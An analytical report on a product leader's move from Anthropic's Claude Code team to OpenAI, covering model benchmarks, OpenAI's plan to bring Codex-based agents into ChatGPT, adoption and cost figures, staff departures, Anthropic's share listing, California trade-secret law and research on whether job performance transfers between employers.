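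Outside testers found the two companies' models very close in November. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one scale. Its *Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gave Fable 5.2 a score of 174, beating GPT-6 Astra's previous record of 169. Top scores had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gap equalled about four months of progress. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra, and on 17 November Epoch reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that it roughly tied with Fable 5.2. The same day, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second, just behind Fable 5.2.

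An OpenAI model had the highest score on Epoch's scale until Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, five days after Wu announced that she was joining OpenAI. OpenAI therefore had no obvious shortage of good models when she announced the move.

These rankings compare models, but customers buy a model and a harness together. Running Claude and GPT in the same harness would show the difference between the models, while running one model in both Claude Code and Codex would show the difference between the harnesses. PitchBook refers to independent tests in which Opus 4.8 led under standardised conditions, and those come close to the first comparison. The second would be most relevant to Wu's product work, but none of the scores above comes from it.

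Even that experiment would have limits. Engineers adapt a harness to how a particular model behaves, as the Claude Code team did when it cut most of its standing instructions for a new generation of models. Claude might do badly in Codex because Codex is a poor harness or because OpenAI built it for GPT. It would also be hard to measure whether people understand what the agent is doing or approve its requests without reading them.

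PitchBook argues that Claude Code itself protects Anthropic from competitors more than benchmark scores do, because companies have built it into the systems they use to test and release software. That would explain why businesses kept paying for Claude while many users preferred OpenAI's models. It would also mean that some of Claude Code's revenue comes from customers who stay because switching is difficult, which OpenAI could not change just by improving Codex.

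### Where OpenAI was behind when it hired Wu

OpenAI trails most clearly in revenue from businesses. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about three times what OpenAI reportedly made in the first quarter. Payment data and surveys from the spring also showed Anthropic ahead among companies, though the lead ranged from small to large depending on the method. Claude Code probably still earned more than Codex in November, since its revenue was higher in February and Anthropic as a whole kept growing, but there are no recent figures for the two products to confirm this.

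OpenAI was closing the gap in model quality, and Epoch's results suggest it had caught up by November. It was perhaps also closing the gap in sales, if Mowshowitz is right about why Anthropic slowed. Codex's user numbers grew very quickly too, but Anthropic publishes no count to compare them with, so they don't show whether OpenAI had overtaken Claude Code. None of these measures shows whether Codex was the worse product apart from its models.

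The catching-up explanation best fits OpenAI's business with companies. OpenAI had competitive models and many more people trying its agents, but far more companies were paying heavily for Anthropic's. Wu had worked on those Anthropic products, and her new job includes working with Turley on products for businesses. Her experience is less obviously suited to the other half of OpenAI's problem, which is that most ChatGPT users are not programmers and few of them use agents at all.

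## OpenAI's plan to bring agents to ChatGPT's users

OpenAI designed its most successful agent for programmers and now wants all ChatGPT users to have it. When Wu joined, the company had released most of the necessary components but had barely begun to combine them. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, and roughly 3 per cent as many people use OpenAI's agents.

### One agent behind every product

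In March 2026, when he was still running only Codex, Sottiaux told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI could take coding agents to "billions of users" if it could make them safe for people without technical skills. Making them safe meant running them in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach.

The May reorganisation put him in charge of ChatGPT as well. Brockman, who had overseen OpenAI's products since Fidji Simo went on medical leave in early April, now took over product strategy permanently. He said in a memo obtained by Wired that OpenAI would "merge ChatGPT and Codex into one unified agentic experience for all", according to The Next Web, a technology news site. Since he gave the combined product to the engineer who had built Codex, OpenAI seems to have decided to base it on Codex's technology and offer it to ChatGPT's users.

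The reorganisation was also meant to simplify OpenAI's product range before a possible stock market listing, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. Brockman kept rebuilding the leadership over the summer. In August, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cited one unnamed source as saying he hoped the new team would take OpenAI past Anthropic in business adoption. Wu's appointment less than three months later fits that aim.

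Sottiaux said in *Meet the OpenAI Engineer Leading ChatGPT's Biggest Transformation Yet* that most of the engineering was turning Codex into a general-purpose agent and then putting it inside ChatGPT. The user asks for something in ordinary language. The agent may write a program, connect directly to another company's software or browse the web to do it, but the user sees none of this. Sottiaux told Fortune that he wanted the same agent to answer a quick question, plan and book a trip, or make a small app that helps a child learn trigonometry.

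### Work, dots and the merger

OpenAI's first big step was ChatGPT Work, which it launched on 9 July with the announcement *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). A user connects Work to email, calendars, shared files or a customer database and describes the result they want. The agent divides the job into steps, sometimes works for hours, and returns a document, spreadsheet, slide deck or small website. It can also repeat a job every morning or start one when a new message arrives. OpenAI advised people to begin with a task they already knew well, such as explaining why a month's spending differed from the budget. This is good advice because someone who has done the job before is more likely to notice a wrong answer.

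On the same day, OpenAI merged the Codex app into a new ChatGPT desktop app and said it would retire Atlas, its web browser. The desktop app included Work on every plan, including the free one, but on phones and the web OpenAI announced Work only for education accounts and the more expensive paid plans. People who used ChatGPT for free on a phone had to install the desktop app on a computer to try Work.

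Dots followed on 29 September at DevDay, OpenAI's annual developer conference. Work normally stops when it finishes a task, while a dot keeps track of a goal between conversations. Each dot has its own computer in the cloud, so it can keep working when its owner's laptop is shut. According to the *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), OpenAI at first limited dots to adults on the Pro and Business Premium plans, and offered large organisations a test version that was off by default. Pro plans start at $100 a month. Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK could not get dots. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*, suggested that strict privacy law might be the reason, because dots remember past conversations and learn their owners' preferences. A month later OpenAI began letting American Pro users exchange text messages with their dots, which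 can also text first.

Agents that do more by themselves have so far been available to fewer of ChatGPT's users. OpenAI intends to reverse this by moving everything into the main product. In an interview a few hours after DevDay, Sottiaux said that users liked what Work could do but sometimes preferred Chat because it was quicker and easier. OpenAI would therefore combine the two and eventually build all the abilities of dots into ChatGPT. *“重置之神”Tibo：我们又进入了“新AI时代”，市场还未理解这三大趋势*, an article by 董, contains a Chinese translation of the interview.

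Separate modes are a particular problem for beginners. People who have only asked ChatGPT questions have little reason to suspect that an agent could do the job, so they are unlikely to choose Work. In a combined product, ChatGPT could offer to do the job when the question comes up. For example, someone who asks how to compare three insurance quotes might get an offer to read the documents and make a table comparing them.

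OpenAI began rolling out the merger to a small group of Pro subscribers on 24 November and planned to extend it in December, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Merges ChatGPT Chat and Work Into One Usage Meter*. Subscribers on the Plus, Pro and Business plans are also due to get a single allowance for Chat, Work and Codex in December. Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users*, explains that OpenAI will measure it in tokens instead of messages, so advanced models and complicated tasks will use it up faster. OpenAI had not said how large the allowance would be. A spokesperson said most subscribers should not run out more often, though a small fraction of the heaviest users might.

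A shared allowance makes the product simpler but could also discourage people from trying agents, because a long task might use up the capacity they need for ordinary questions later in the week. OpenAI has partly dealt with this by exempting Instant, its fastest kind of chat. People who use the slower, more capable models for their questions will still have to split their allowance between those questions and agents.

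### Other companies' software

To manage someone's life, an agent needs access to the services they already use to organise it. Chinese super apps such as WeChat and Alipay provided much of the payment and messaging infrastructure themselves. American users, according to the profile of Sottiaux, already have Gmail, credit cards and Venmo. OpenAI therefore has to connect to services it does not own.

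OpenAI does this mainly through plugins, which let ChatGPT read from and act in another company's product. Since DevDay, developers have been able to give plugins their own panels and file editors inside ChatGPT. Connected services can also start an automation when something changes, such as when new information arrives in a channel the user wants summarised. *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026), a hands-on review of the DevDay launches, describes a directory of these plugins and automatic recommendations during conversations. OpenAI also opened a separate marketplace where large customers can buy approved software with money they have already committed to spend with OpenAI.

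Sottiaux considered this the most underrated part of the event. In the interview that 董 reports, he said OpenAI would pay the makers of heavily used plugins a share of revenue. It would track how many users came back to a plugin and how well it worked, and would stop recommending bad ones. Those measures would be a better test than the number of installations, because people often install something once and forget it.

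OpenAI also lets some Plus and Pro subscribers use their ChatGPT allowance in other companies' apps and set a limit for each app. About 15 partners took part at the start. Small developers can then offer AI features without paying for every user's computing, and subscribers have more reason to keep their subscriptions.

The value of OpenAI's offer to developers depends heavily on which users their plugins reach. Plugins also work in ordinary chat, and OpenAI made its iCloud mail and calendar plugins available on all plans, so the potential market is larger than Work's users. But a plugin that is useful only during long tasks has a much smaller market than 1.2 billion people.

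Some partners also have reason to be wary. At DevDay, OpenAI introduced its own pages for writing and a shared workspace called Space, and it added slides in October. Shipper says the suite is meant to replace Google Docs, Microsoft Word and Notion. He found that agents edited documents much faster in it than in Google Docs, because there a dot has to use a browser interface designed for people. Sottiaux used Notion as an example of a company that will get a lot of traffic from agents once it opens itself to them, but Notion would then be paying to serve a competitor's agents.

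### How many people use the agents

Codex and ChatGPT Work had 35 million weekly users by the September count. Sottiaux put ChatGPT's audience at about 1.2 billion, which 新浪网's report on the same conference gives as a weekly figure. The simplest estimate of how far agents have spread is therefore 2.9 per cent of ChatGPT's users, or about one in 34.

This ratio is only rough. If OpenAI added the totals for Codex and Work, it double-counted anyone who used both. If everyone used both, there would be only 17.5 million people, or about 1.5 per cent. Some programmers may also use Codex without using ChatGPT for anything else, so the 35 million may not all be among the 1.2 billion. A weekly user may have given an agent one small task or had several agents running all week.

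The same calculation for June gives a little over half of one per cent, based on more than 5 million Codex users and the spring figure of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. The rise to 2.9 per cent is the best evidence that ChatGPT's reach helps OpenAI attract people to agents. OpenAI put an agent in ChatGPT, which people already used, and within three months the number of weekly agent users grew about sevenfold. Not all of the increase came from existing ChatGPT users, but it seems unlikely that so many people would have found a separate programming app in one summer.

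*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) is a more detailed study of the period just before Work, covering the use of Codex and ChatGPT up to 11 June. It reports how many of the people active on either product in the previous 28 days had used Codex at least once. It also reports Codex's share of the output tokens, the text the models produced.

| Group | Share who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
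|---|---|---|
| People with personal accounts | under 1% | 16.5% |
| People with business accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | almost all | 99.8% |

The figure usually quoted for OpenAI's staff is 98 per cent. The first row includes free personal accounts, so the share among paying users was almost certainly higher. The study also treats Codex as the agent and ChatGPT as the chatbot, although their uses already overlapped. About 22 per cent of ChatGPT exchanges used an outside tool such as a web browser, and about 40 per cent of Codex exchanges used none. The Codex column therefore leaves out some people who were getting small amounts of agent work from ChatGPT.

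The difference between the columns shows how heavily a small group used Codex. If 1 per cent of people with personal accounts had used it, each of them would have received about 20 times as much text from Codex as the average personal account holder received from ChatGPT. The true share was below 1 per cent, so the multiple was higher. For business accounts, the multiple was about ten.

OpenAI has not published an update with the same three groups. Its later figures show that weekly Codex users at its business customers have grown 108-fold in legal departments since February, 41-fold in sales and fivefold in engineering. However, engineering started from a far higher base, and growth rates do not show what proportion of lawyers use Codex. The count will be harder to interpret once Chat and Work merge into one product, because OpenAI will have to decide whether a question that led ChatGPT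 to open two web pages counts as using an agent.

### Room to grow or a lack of interest

OpenAI's own history supports the optimistic reading of the gap. Its staff switched to agents gradually, even though they knew the models well and had no limits on use. About 40 per cent of them used Codex in August 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex*. At that time, the average employee got less than a tenth of their tokens from it. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that engineers moved most of their use to Codex by December, but lawyers, recruiters and finance staff did so only around April 2026. Since OpenAI's lawyers took about a year after Codex's release to make the switch, low use among the general public in June is hardly surprising.

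Until July, ordinary users also had to find a product that OpenAI had designed for software developers, and most had probably never seen it. The figure of under 1 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how many people would accept an agent's help if ChatGPT offered it when they asked a question.

Wharton's *From Asking to Doing*, the American business school's summary of the study, concludes that adoption depends less on the technology than on how well an organisation supports it. An agent is more useful when someone has already connected it to the right files, a manager has approved its use and colleagues can show each other what works. Wharton has some connection to the study, since Prasanna Tambe, who co-wrote it, works there and was a paid contractor for OpenAI. But the explanation is plausible, and if it is right, OpenAI can raise the 17 per cent by helping companies prepare.

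It is less encouraging for people at home, who have no IT department. It also cannot show that OpenAI's staff are merely ahead of everyone else. They work for the company that sells the product, many help build it, and they are encouraged to use it as much as they like. A customer at an insurance firm with a weekly usage allowance may never have the same reasons to change how they work, however good the agent becomes.

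OpenAI's earlier agents for ChatGPT's users, Operator and ChatGPT Agent, never saw significant adoption. The models have improved a great deal since then, but those products show that placing an agent inside ChatGPT is not enough by itself to make it widely used.

Many people may also have few tasks that suit an agent. In research that Johnston and colleagues cite, nearly half of ChatGPT prompts were requests for information or advice, which a chatbot already handles well. By contrast, about a quarter of Codex users with personal accounts had, by May 2026, requested at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours, by OpenAI's automatic estimate. People who program or analyse data for a living have many such tasks. Outside work, most people do not often face an eight-hour task at a computer, but they have plenty of small, tedious ones, such as chasing a refund or finding a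 date that suits six friends.

Checking an agent's work takes effort too. Andrew Hall, a professor at Stanford's business school, asked Claude Code to update a paper on voting by mail that he had published five years earlier. He told Axios in *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) that it gathered new data, ran the analysis and drafted a paper with little prompting. A graduate student he hired to audit the result by hand found that the agent had done much of it correctly but had made several errors and missed some of the data. Models have improved since then, but most people who ask an agent to do their taxes will not have someone qualified to check its answer.

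Agents may also annoy the people they contact. Many OpenAI employees connect ChatGPT to Slack, the workplace messaging service. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced in August, Brockman wrote that their colleagues dislike getting requests from it, even for favours they would gladly do if the employee asked directly. People outside OpenAI, such as a plumber or a school secretary, may be less patient with a stranger's agent.

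Sottiaux said in the interview after DevDay that working with AI still felt somewhat clumsy, and that he was tired of choosing among models and settings. Shipper tested dots around the same time and found his both useful and frustrating. It warned him that a new flight would clash with a meeting request he had not yet read. But it also lost messages, had trouble with permissions and sometimes could not tell which computer it should be working on. He used it more often than he started new Codex tasks, but advised most readers to wait a week or two.

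The optimistic reading is better supported for office work. Business use was already substantial before Work existed, and departments with no programmers have since taken up agents quickly. There is much less evidence that people want agents outside their jobs. The most useful number would be the share of people who tried Work in July and still used it in November. Sottiaux says OpenAI will judge plugins by how many users return, but the totals it has announced for its own agents don't separate returning users from people trying them for the first time.

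### What a mass audience would cost

OpenAI has been loosening its limits on chat while continuing to ration agents. The Decoder relayed a senior employee's remark to the Financial Times that "Chat is dead". But Engadget's *OpenAI will no longer limit how many texts free accounts can send* reports that in August OpenAI removed the limits on text messages for users of the free plan and the cheap Go plan. Exempting Instant from the shared allowance in December follows the same approach, and OpenAI can evidently afford to give simple chat away.

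OpenAI limits how much agent work ChatGPT Plus users can do. It dropped its five-hour limits on Work and Codex after releasing the GPT-5.6 model in July, then brought them back in August for people on the $20 Plus plan, as Android Authority's *ChatGPT Plus users have annoying limits to slow them down once again* (2026) reported. These limits apply on top of a weekly allowance. In a post quoted by the technology site tbreak, Sottiaux said that spreading use over the day evens out the load on OpenAI's computers, and that newer users were accidentally using up a whole week's allowance and then wondering why the product had stopped. The second problem is an obstacle for a mass product, because beginners can't tell beforehand how much of their allowance a request will use.

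The June figures suggest that if ten times as many people with personal accounts had used Codex, each as heavily as the existing users, and nobody had used ChatGPT less, OpenAI would have had to produce about two and a half times as much text for personal accounts. Even then, fewer than one in ten people with those accounts would have been using Codex. Later users would probably use it less heavily, which would lower the total. But output doesn't include the text an agent has to reread at each step, so it probably understates how much more an agent costs than a chat.

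Dots are likely to be even more expensive. Each one has a cloud computer, runs on OpenAI's flagship Astra model and may work without being asked. Sottiaux added that OpenAI uses a large amount of computing power to watch the main agent for risky actions, on top of what the task itself needs. OpenAI did not count dots toward subscribers' allowances for the first month and said it would set terms afterwards.

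The company has also struggled to settle its prices. At DevDay it introduced a $500 monthly plan and reduced what new subscribers got for $200. A month later it cancelled the reduction and doubled the agent allowance on the $100 and $500 plans. Those changes may reflect cheaper computing, unhappy customers or competition from Anthropic, but OpenAI did not say which.

Falling costs could solve much of this. Forlini reports that GPT-6.1 Sol offered nearly the same intelligence as GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price. Sottiaux expects models to keep getting cheaper and faster very quickly, and advised developers to plan for technology about ten times better within a year. 董 summarizes this as a tenfold reduction in cost, which is more specific than what Sottiaux said. Even with such a reduction, OpenAI would have to persuade more people to pay or find another way to make money from free users,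 because small costs per task add up when hundreds of millions of people leave an agent running.

### Competitors with the same idea

Anthropic merged chat and Cowork in September, about two months before OpenAI started its small test. Both companies went from a coding agent to office work and then brought the office agent into their chat product, so they evidently reached similar conclusions about what users found confusing. Anthropic's task was easier in some ways because it has fewer users to teach. OpenAI's combined product has to work for a company's finance department and also for someone who has never paid for ChatGPT. Business customers may matter more financially, because they now provide over half of OpenAI's revenue, according to remarks by Brockman that 钛媒体 relayed in November.

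The closest competitors in personal agents are Meta's Muse, xAI's Grok Bots and an assistant called Instinct. Shipper told people who already relied on one of them that switching to dots was probably not worth it unless they also used ChatGPT or Codex a lot. An agent becomes more useful as it learns its owner's habits and gains access to their accounts, so the first one a person adopts has an advantage over later ones.

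This weakens the argument that OpenAI's audience will decide the competition. Meta can promote Muse to the people who use Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and xAI can promote Grok Bots on X. ChatGPT's users already open it to get help from an AI, so an offer to take over a task is more natural there than in a social media feed. But OpenAI released dots only to subscribers on its most expensive plans and left out much of Europe, so most of ChatGPT's users could not choose one.

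## What one product leader can bring to a rival

Anthropic and OpenAI now build similar agents, so most of what Wu learned at Anthropic is relevant at OpenAI. But some of that knowledge legally belongs to Anthropic, and some of her success depended on colleagues and models she left behind. She was also one of several well-known people who changed companies in 2026, not all in the same direction.

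### Who moved

Three people left the Claude Code team in about a week. 钛媒体 dates Anthony Morris's exit to 23 October and Thariq Shihipar's to the next day, while 爱范儿 puts both on the 24th. Wu's last day was the 30th. Morris was still answering users' complaints about the desktop version in mid-October. He called leaving the hardest decision of his career and joked that he would finally have time to play *GTA 6*. Shihipar said he would rest before starting something new, and recommended following several colleagues, including Wu. Ten days later she announced that she had left too.

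Wu, Shihipar and the marketer Austin Lau have all joined OpenAI, while the designer Jenny Wen went to xAI. On 18 November, Arfur Grok, an X account that tracks job changes at AI companies, reported that Morris had joined OpenAI too, but this is still unconfirmed. According to a 25 November story by the Chinese financial outlet 财闻, the same account reported Shihipar's move before he or OpenAI had confirmed it. Shihipar announced the move within about a day. That makes the claim about Morris more believable, though it is only one correct report.

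Anthropic had been hiring from OpenAI as well. Clive Chan, the second person OpenAI hired for its custom chip programme, announced in June that he had joined Anthropic after about two and a half years at OpenAI. He cited Anthropic's talent, values and ambition, according to Pulse 2.0, a business news site, but he also praised OpenAI's chip design team and doubted that a better one existed. Several former OpenAI employees had already moved to Anthropic by July (Chang, 2026, *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*).

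Andrej Karpathy's move is a less direct example because he left OpenAI in 2024, more than two years before he joined Anthropic. *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) also lists a co-founder of xAI and Microsoft's president of AI platform among Anthropic's recruits.

These moves make it hard to treat Wu's departure as a sign that talented people were abandoning Anthropic. OpenAI hired people who had designed, built and promoted Claude Code, while Anthropic's best-known recruits worked on research, chips and infrastructure. Each company may have been hiring for what it lacked, but this is a small sample of moves that made the news.

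### The listing and the money

Wu left 20 days before Anthropic's shares began trading. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus. In August, the listing was expected in late September or early October, according to *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*, the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard's version of a report by The Information. The prospectus became public only on 26 October, and trading began on 19 November at an issue price of $83. Someone who decided in August to leave at the end of October could therefore have expected to leave after the listing. There is no evidence that Wu planned it that way, but given the delay, leaving before the listing looks less deliberate.

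Even if she had stayed another 20 days, she probably could not have sold shares on the market. Companies normally impose a lock-up after a listing, usually 180 days, during which existing shareholders cannot sell. A lock-up of that length starting on 19 November would end in mid-May 2027. The August report said Anthropic was considering a longer lock-up, and whether to let existing shareholders sell some shares in the offering itself.

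Anthropic employees had already had one chance to sell shares that year. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) described a February plan to let some of them sell to investors at a valuation of at least $350 billion. The sale closed in April, and some investors got fewer shares than they wanted because employees chose to keep theirs, according to TenderOffer.co's *Anthropic Completes Tender Offer, But Employees Hold Onto Shares* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. Employees who kept their shares gained, since Anthropic was worth about $1 trillion in November even after a poor first week of trading. It is not publicly known whether Wu sold any.

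Technology companies usually hand over an employee's shares gradually, often over four years. If Wu had a four-year schedule starting in August 2024, she would have earned a little over half of her original grant by the end of October 2026 and lost the rest by leaving. Her real terms could be quite different, especially since she left and came back in 2025. But anyone who gives up unearned shares in Anthropic, which is worth about $1 trillion, loses a lot of money, so Wu had a financial reason to stay unless OpenAI made up the difference.

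爱范儿 writes that OpenAI spent heavily to hire Shihipar and the others as a group, but gives no figure. Wu's pay is also unknown, so outsiders can't show that she moved for the money.

Wu denied that the timing of share sales affected her decision, 凤凰网科技 reported, citing Business Insider. Her denial answers people who wondered why she had not waited, but it doesn't cover her pay at OpenAI, which she had no obligation to discuss.

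Shihipar explained his move more fully when he announced it. 云头条's *Claude Code 大牛 Thariq 跳槽 OpenAI* (2026) reported that he was proud of his work at Anthropic, would keep supporting his former colleagues and thought both companies would play important roles. He believed he could contribute most at OpenAI, where he looked forward to making products for more than a billion people. He also called the movement of people and ideas one of Silicon Valley's strengths. His later reply to the accusation about money is consistent with this. Neither statement rules out a large pay rise, though a rise would not necessarily mean his reasons were insincere.

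Wu, Morris and Shihipar had all left Anthropic before its shares began trading, so the fall in the share price cannot have influenced their departures, although 爱范儿 presents both as part of a bad month for the company. The shares closed 17 per cent above the issue price on their first day and dropped below it, to $81.91, on 24 November. Some investors may have sold because of the departures, but 爱范儿 points to weaker market sentiment and says the underwriters had already used up one means of supporting the price. 财闻 reports that the market expects more people to leave once employees can sell their shares.

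### Two weeks at Cursor

Wu's earlier departure is the only other evidence of how she makes this kind of decision. In July 2025, she and Boris Cherny left Anthropic for Anysphere, the startup that makes the Cursor code editor. The Information reported that Cherny would be Anysphere's chief architect and head of engineering, and Wu its head of product. Both returned to Anthropic about two weeks later.

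Cherny has since said on Lenny Rachitsky's podcast that he joined Cursor because he admired its product and team, but missed Anthropic's mission once he was there. His account is plausible, but he gave it several months later as the head of an Anthropic product, so it is also the version his employer would prefer. We can't tell from it why Wu went or why she returned.

Other explanations are guesses. Anthropic may have offered the pair better terms, or the jobs may not have been what they expected. Cherny stayed at Anthropic when Wu went to OpenAI, which undercuts 钛媒体's interpretation of the episode as a sign that the two always seemed to come and go together.

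Short stays are not unusual among senior people in AI. Fortune (2025) reported that John Schulman, another co-founder of OpenAI, left Anthropic after five months to join a startup founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief. His reasons were unclear too. After Wu's two weeks at Cursor, OpenAI cannot assume that she will stay. That time was also far too short to test whether she could repeat her success elsewhere.

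### What she may legally take

California law lets Wu work for a direct competitor immediately. Anthropic and OpenAI are both based in San Francisco, and Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids almost any contract that stops a person from practising their profession, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. This covers non-compete agreements, which bar a former employee from joining a rival for a time and which employers can enforce in many other places. A change that took effect in 2024 also made it unlawful for an employer to try to enforce one, even if the employee signed it in another state.

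She still cannot take Anthropic's trade secrets. California and federal law both define a trade secret as information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret. Source code, unreleased product plans and the results of private tests can all qualify. General skill does not qualify, so Wu can use her sense of when a feature is ready for customers, but she cannot copy an internal document listing Anthropic's planned feature release dates.

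The difficult cases lie between these. Suppose Anthropic tested three ways of combining chat with Cowork, and two of them badly confused users. Knowing which two failed would save OpenAI time as it combines Chat and Work. The test results could be a trade secret even though they describe failures. But Wu cannot forget them, and if she objects to a similar design at OpenAI, it may be impossible to tell whether she is relying on the tests or on ordinary judgement.

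California courts have mostly resolved this problem in favour of the employee. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a sales executive left a lock manufacturer for a similar job at its rival Kwikset. His old employer argued that he would inevitably use what he knew. The appeal court rejected that theory because it would in effect turn a confidentiality agreement into a non-compete agreement after the fact. An employer in California therefore needs more than a similar job as evidence that someone has taken or used a secret, or is threatening to.

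It can be hard to hold the new employer responsible, as a dispute between xAI and OpenAI shows. In September 2025, xAI sued OpenAI in federal court in California, accusing it of hiring xAI employees to obtain trade secrets. According to the complaint, some of them had copied source code or other confidential material before leaving. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to revise it. She found that xAI had described what its former employees did, but had not adequately alleged that OpenAI encouraged them to steal anything or used what they took. By that reasoning, it may look suspicious when several people move to the same rival, but that may not be enough for a case against the rival.

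None of the coverage of Wu's move reports such an accusation against her or OpenAI, though reporters' loose language about hiring can suggest otherwise. The Decoder's *Anthropic poaches OpenAI's second-ever chip engineer as both companies race toward IPOs* says Chan is bringing all his OpenAI chip knowledge with him. In one sense he can't avoid this, but the law allows him to use only part of that knowledge.

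Some of what OpenAI might want is already public. 云头条 notes that Shihipar described the design of Claude Code's tools in detail on Anthropic's official blog, including AskUserQuestion, which lets the agent ask what the user wants before it continues. OpenAI could copy such an idea without hiring anyone. Judging when the agent should ask is harder to learn from a blog post, because too many questions annoy users and too few lead to work nobody wanted.

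### Does performance move with the person?

The best-known research on this subject is about stock analysts, who study companies and advise investors on their shares. Their work looks highly portable, because an analyst who moves to a rival firm can follow the same companies and call the same clients.

*Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) compared the later rankings of star analysts who changed employers with those of stars who stayed, using data on American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. Stars were analysts who appeared in *Institutional Investor* magazine's annual rankings, which are based on votes by professional investors. The movers' performance fell immediately and remained lower for at least five years. In an earlier article on the same research, which covered about 1,050 stars at 78 firms, Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004) put the average fall at about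 20 per cent.

The analysts' performance after moving depended heavily on where they went. It fell most for those who joined a firm with weaker resources. Those who moved between comparable firms did worse for two years and then recovered. Analysts who joined a stronger firm, or who brought members of their team, had no significant decline. Part of what looked like individual performance had probably come from the old firm's researchers, sales staff and procedures.

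People do not change jobs at random, so a decline after a move may not be caused by the move. An analyst who senses that their best years are ending may be more willing to accept a rival's offer, and their performance would have fallen even if they had stayed. The differences between kinds of move make this less convincing as a complete explanation, but they don't rule it out, since stronger firms may also be better at choosing whom to hire.

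Huckman and Pisano (2006) avoided much of this problem in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* by studying heart surgeons who operated at more than one hospital during the same period. They examined over 38,000 procedures by about 200 surgeons in Pennsylvania. Patients were less likely to die when their surgeon had recently done more operations at the same hospital. More operations at other hospitals did not have the same benefit. Each surgeon had the same manual skill and training everywhere, so familiarity with a particular team and its equipment seems to have mattered.

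If OpenAI counts as comparable to Anthropic, the analyst study would predict about two weaker years for Wu. That is a very long time in this industry, where Claude Code had been public for only 20 months when she left. But although OpenAI's models are similar in quality to Anthropic's, it has a far larger audience and a weaker business with companies, so which firm is stronger for her work could depend on the project.

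### Why a product manager is different

A product manager has no individual record comparable to an analyst's published forecasts or a surgeon's patient outcomes. Claude Code's revenue reflects the work of Wu, Cherny, the researchers who trained Claude and many others, so there is no measure of her individual performance that could show a decline after her move from Anthropic to OpenAI.

Wu's work probably depended more on colleagues than an analyst's does. In Anthropic's own history of Claude Code, which 钛媒体 draws on, she recalled sending Cherny long feedback messages about the early prototype. He often replied that he had already built the feature she wanted or fixed the bug. At OpenAI, she may spot problems just as well but achieve less if requests have to pass through several teams before anyone acts on them.

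Other parts of her experience should be easier to use elsewhere. Before the February 2025 launch, people testing the tool were unenthusiastic and complained about bugs, but the team released it on schedule. She saw the product recover from that start, so she may be slower to abandon another that begins badly. This experience can also mislead her, because programmers tolerated flaws in an early tool that they ran in a terminal, and someone who lets an agent answer their email may be much less forgiving.

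*Are Leaders Portable?* (Groysberg, McLean and Nohria, 2006) comes closer to Wu's situation, since it followed 20 executives who left General Electric to run other companies. When an executive's experience matched what the new company needed, its shares beat expected returns by about 14 per cent a year. When it did not, the shares fell short by about 40 per cent a year. A manager who is excellent at cutting costs, for example, may not help a company that needs to grow. Twenty cases are too few for those percentages to mean much by themselves, and a chief executive has far more power than Wu. Still, the difference between good and bad matches fits the analyst results.

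On that basis, Wu looks like a fairly good match for OpenAI's plans for office work and a weaker one for its plans for free ChatGPT users. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, was leaving after less than a year and that Dali Rajic would replace her. Wu will therefore have to sell to businesses alongside people who are still learning how OpenAI works too.

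The points above concern whether Wu can perform as well at OpenAI as she did at Anthropic. Even if she can't, she could still make OpenAI's products better than they would have been without her.

Research on "learning by hiring" measures that kind of gain more directly. Singh and Agrawal (2011), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, studied patents by inventors who changed firms. Patents cite the earlier patents they build on, so citations help show where ideas came from. After hiring an inventor, a firm cited that person's older patents about 219 per cent more than a comparison with similar patents would predict. But almost half of the increase came from the inventors citing their own earlier work, and their role remained important for years instead of fading as colleagues learned from them.

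If product knowledge behaves like that, much of what Wu brings will be useful only while she is there and has the authority to apply it. A five-month stay like Schulman's would then be worth little to her employer. But patents record technical inventions, while much of a product manager's influence is over what a company decides not to build. Those decisions leave no citations, and colleagues may absorb them faster than a patented method because following them takes no specialist training.

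Some firms learn more from new employees than others do. *Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Geraldine Wu, 2003) used patents to follow engineers who moved from American firms to foreign ones. The new employers learned more when the engineer's expertise was distant from their own, when the engineer worked outside their core technologies, and when the employer was less tied to established ways of doing things. Chan's move fits this pattern well, because Anthropic had a great deal to learn from him. In April, it was only considering its own chips and had no team dedicated to them, according to The Decoder.

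Wu probably has unusual knowledge of how large companies adopted Claude Code and came to spend so much on it. She also knows how office workers without programming experience used Cowork in its first months. Advice on either could be more useful to OpenAI than advice on coding agents in general, because the company already had Codex.

### Hiring several people

In the analyst study, people who moved with colleagues did not suffer a significant decline, so OpenAI's other hires may matter more than one would expect from their number. Wu does not have to explain to Shihipar why Claude Code worked as it did, and he can judge whether her ideas are practical. Lau knows how Anthropic presented the product to developers. Together they can reproduce some working habits that a newcomer would struggle to introduce alone.

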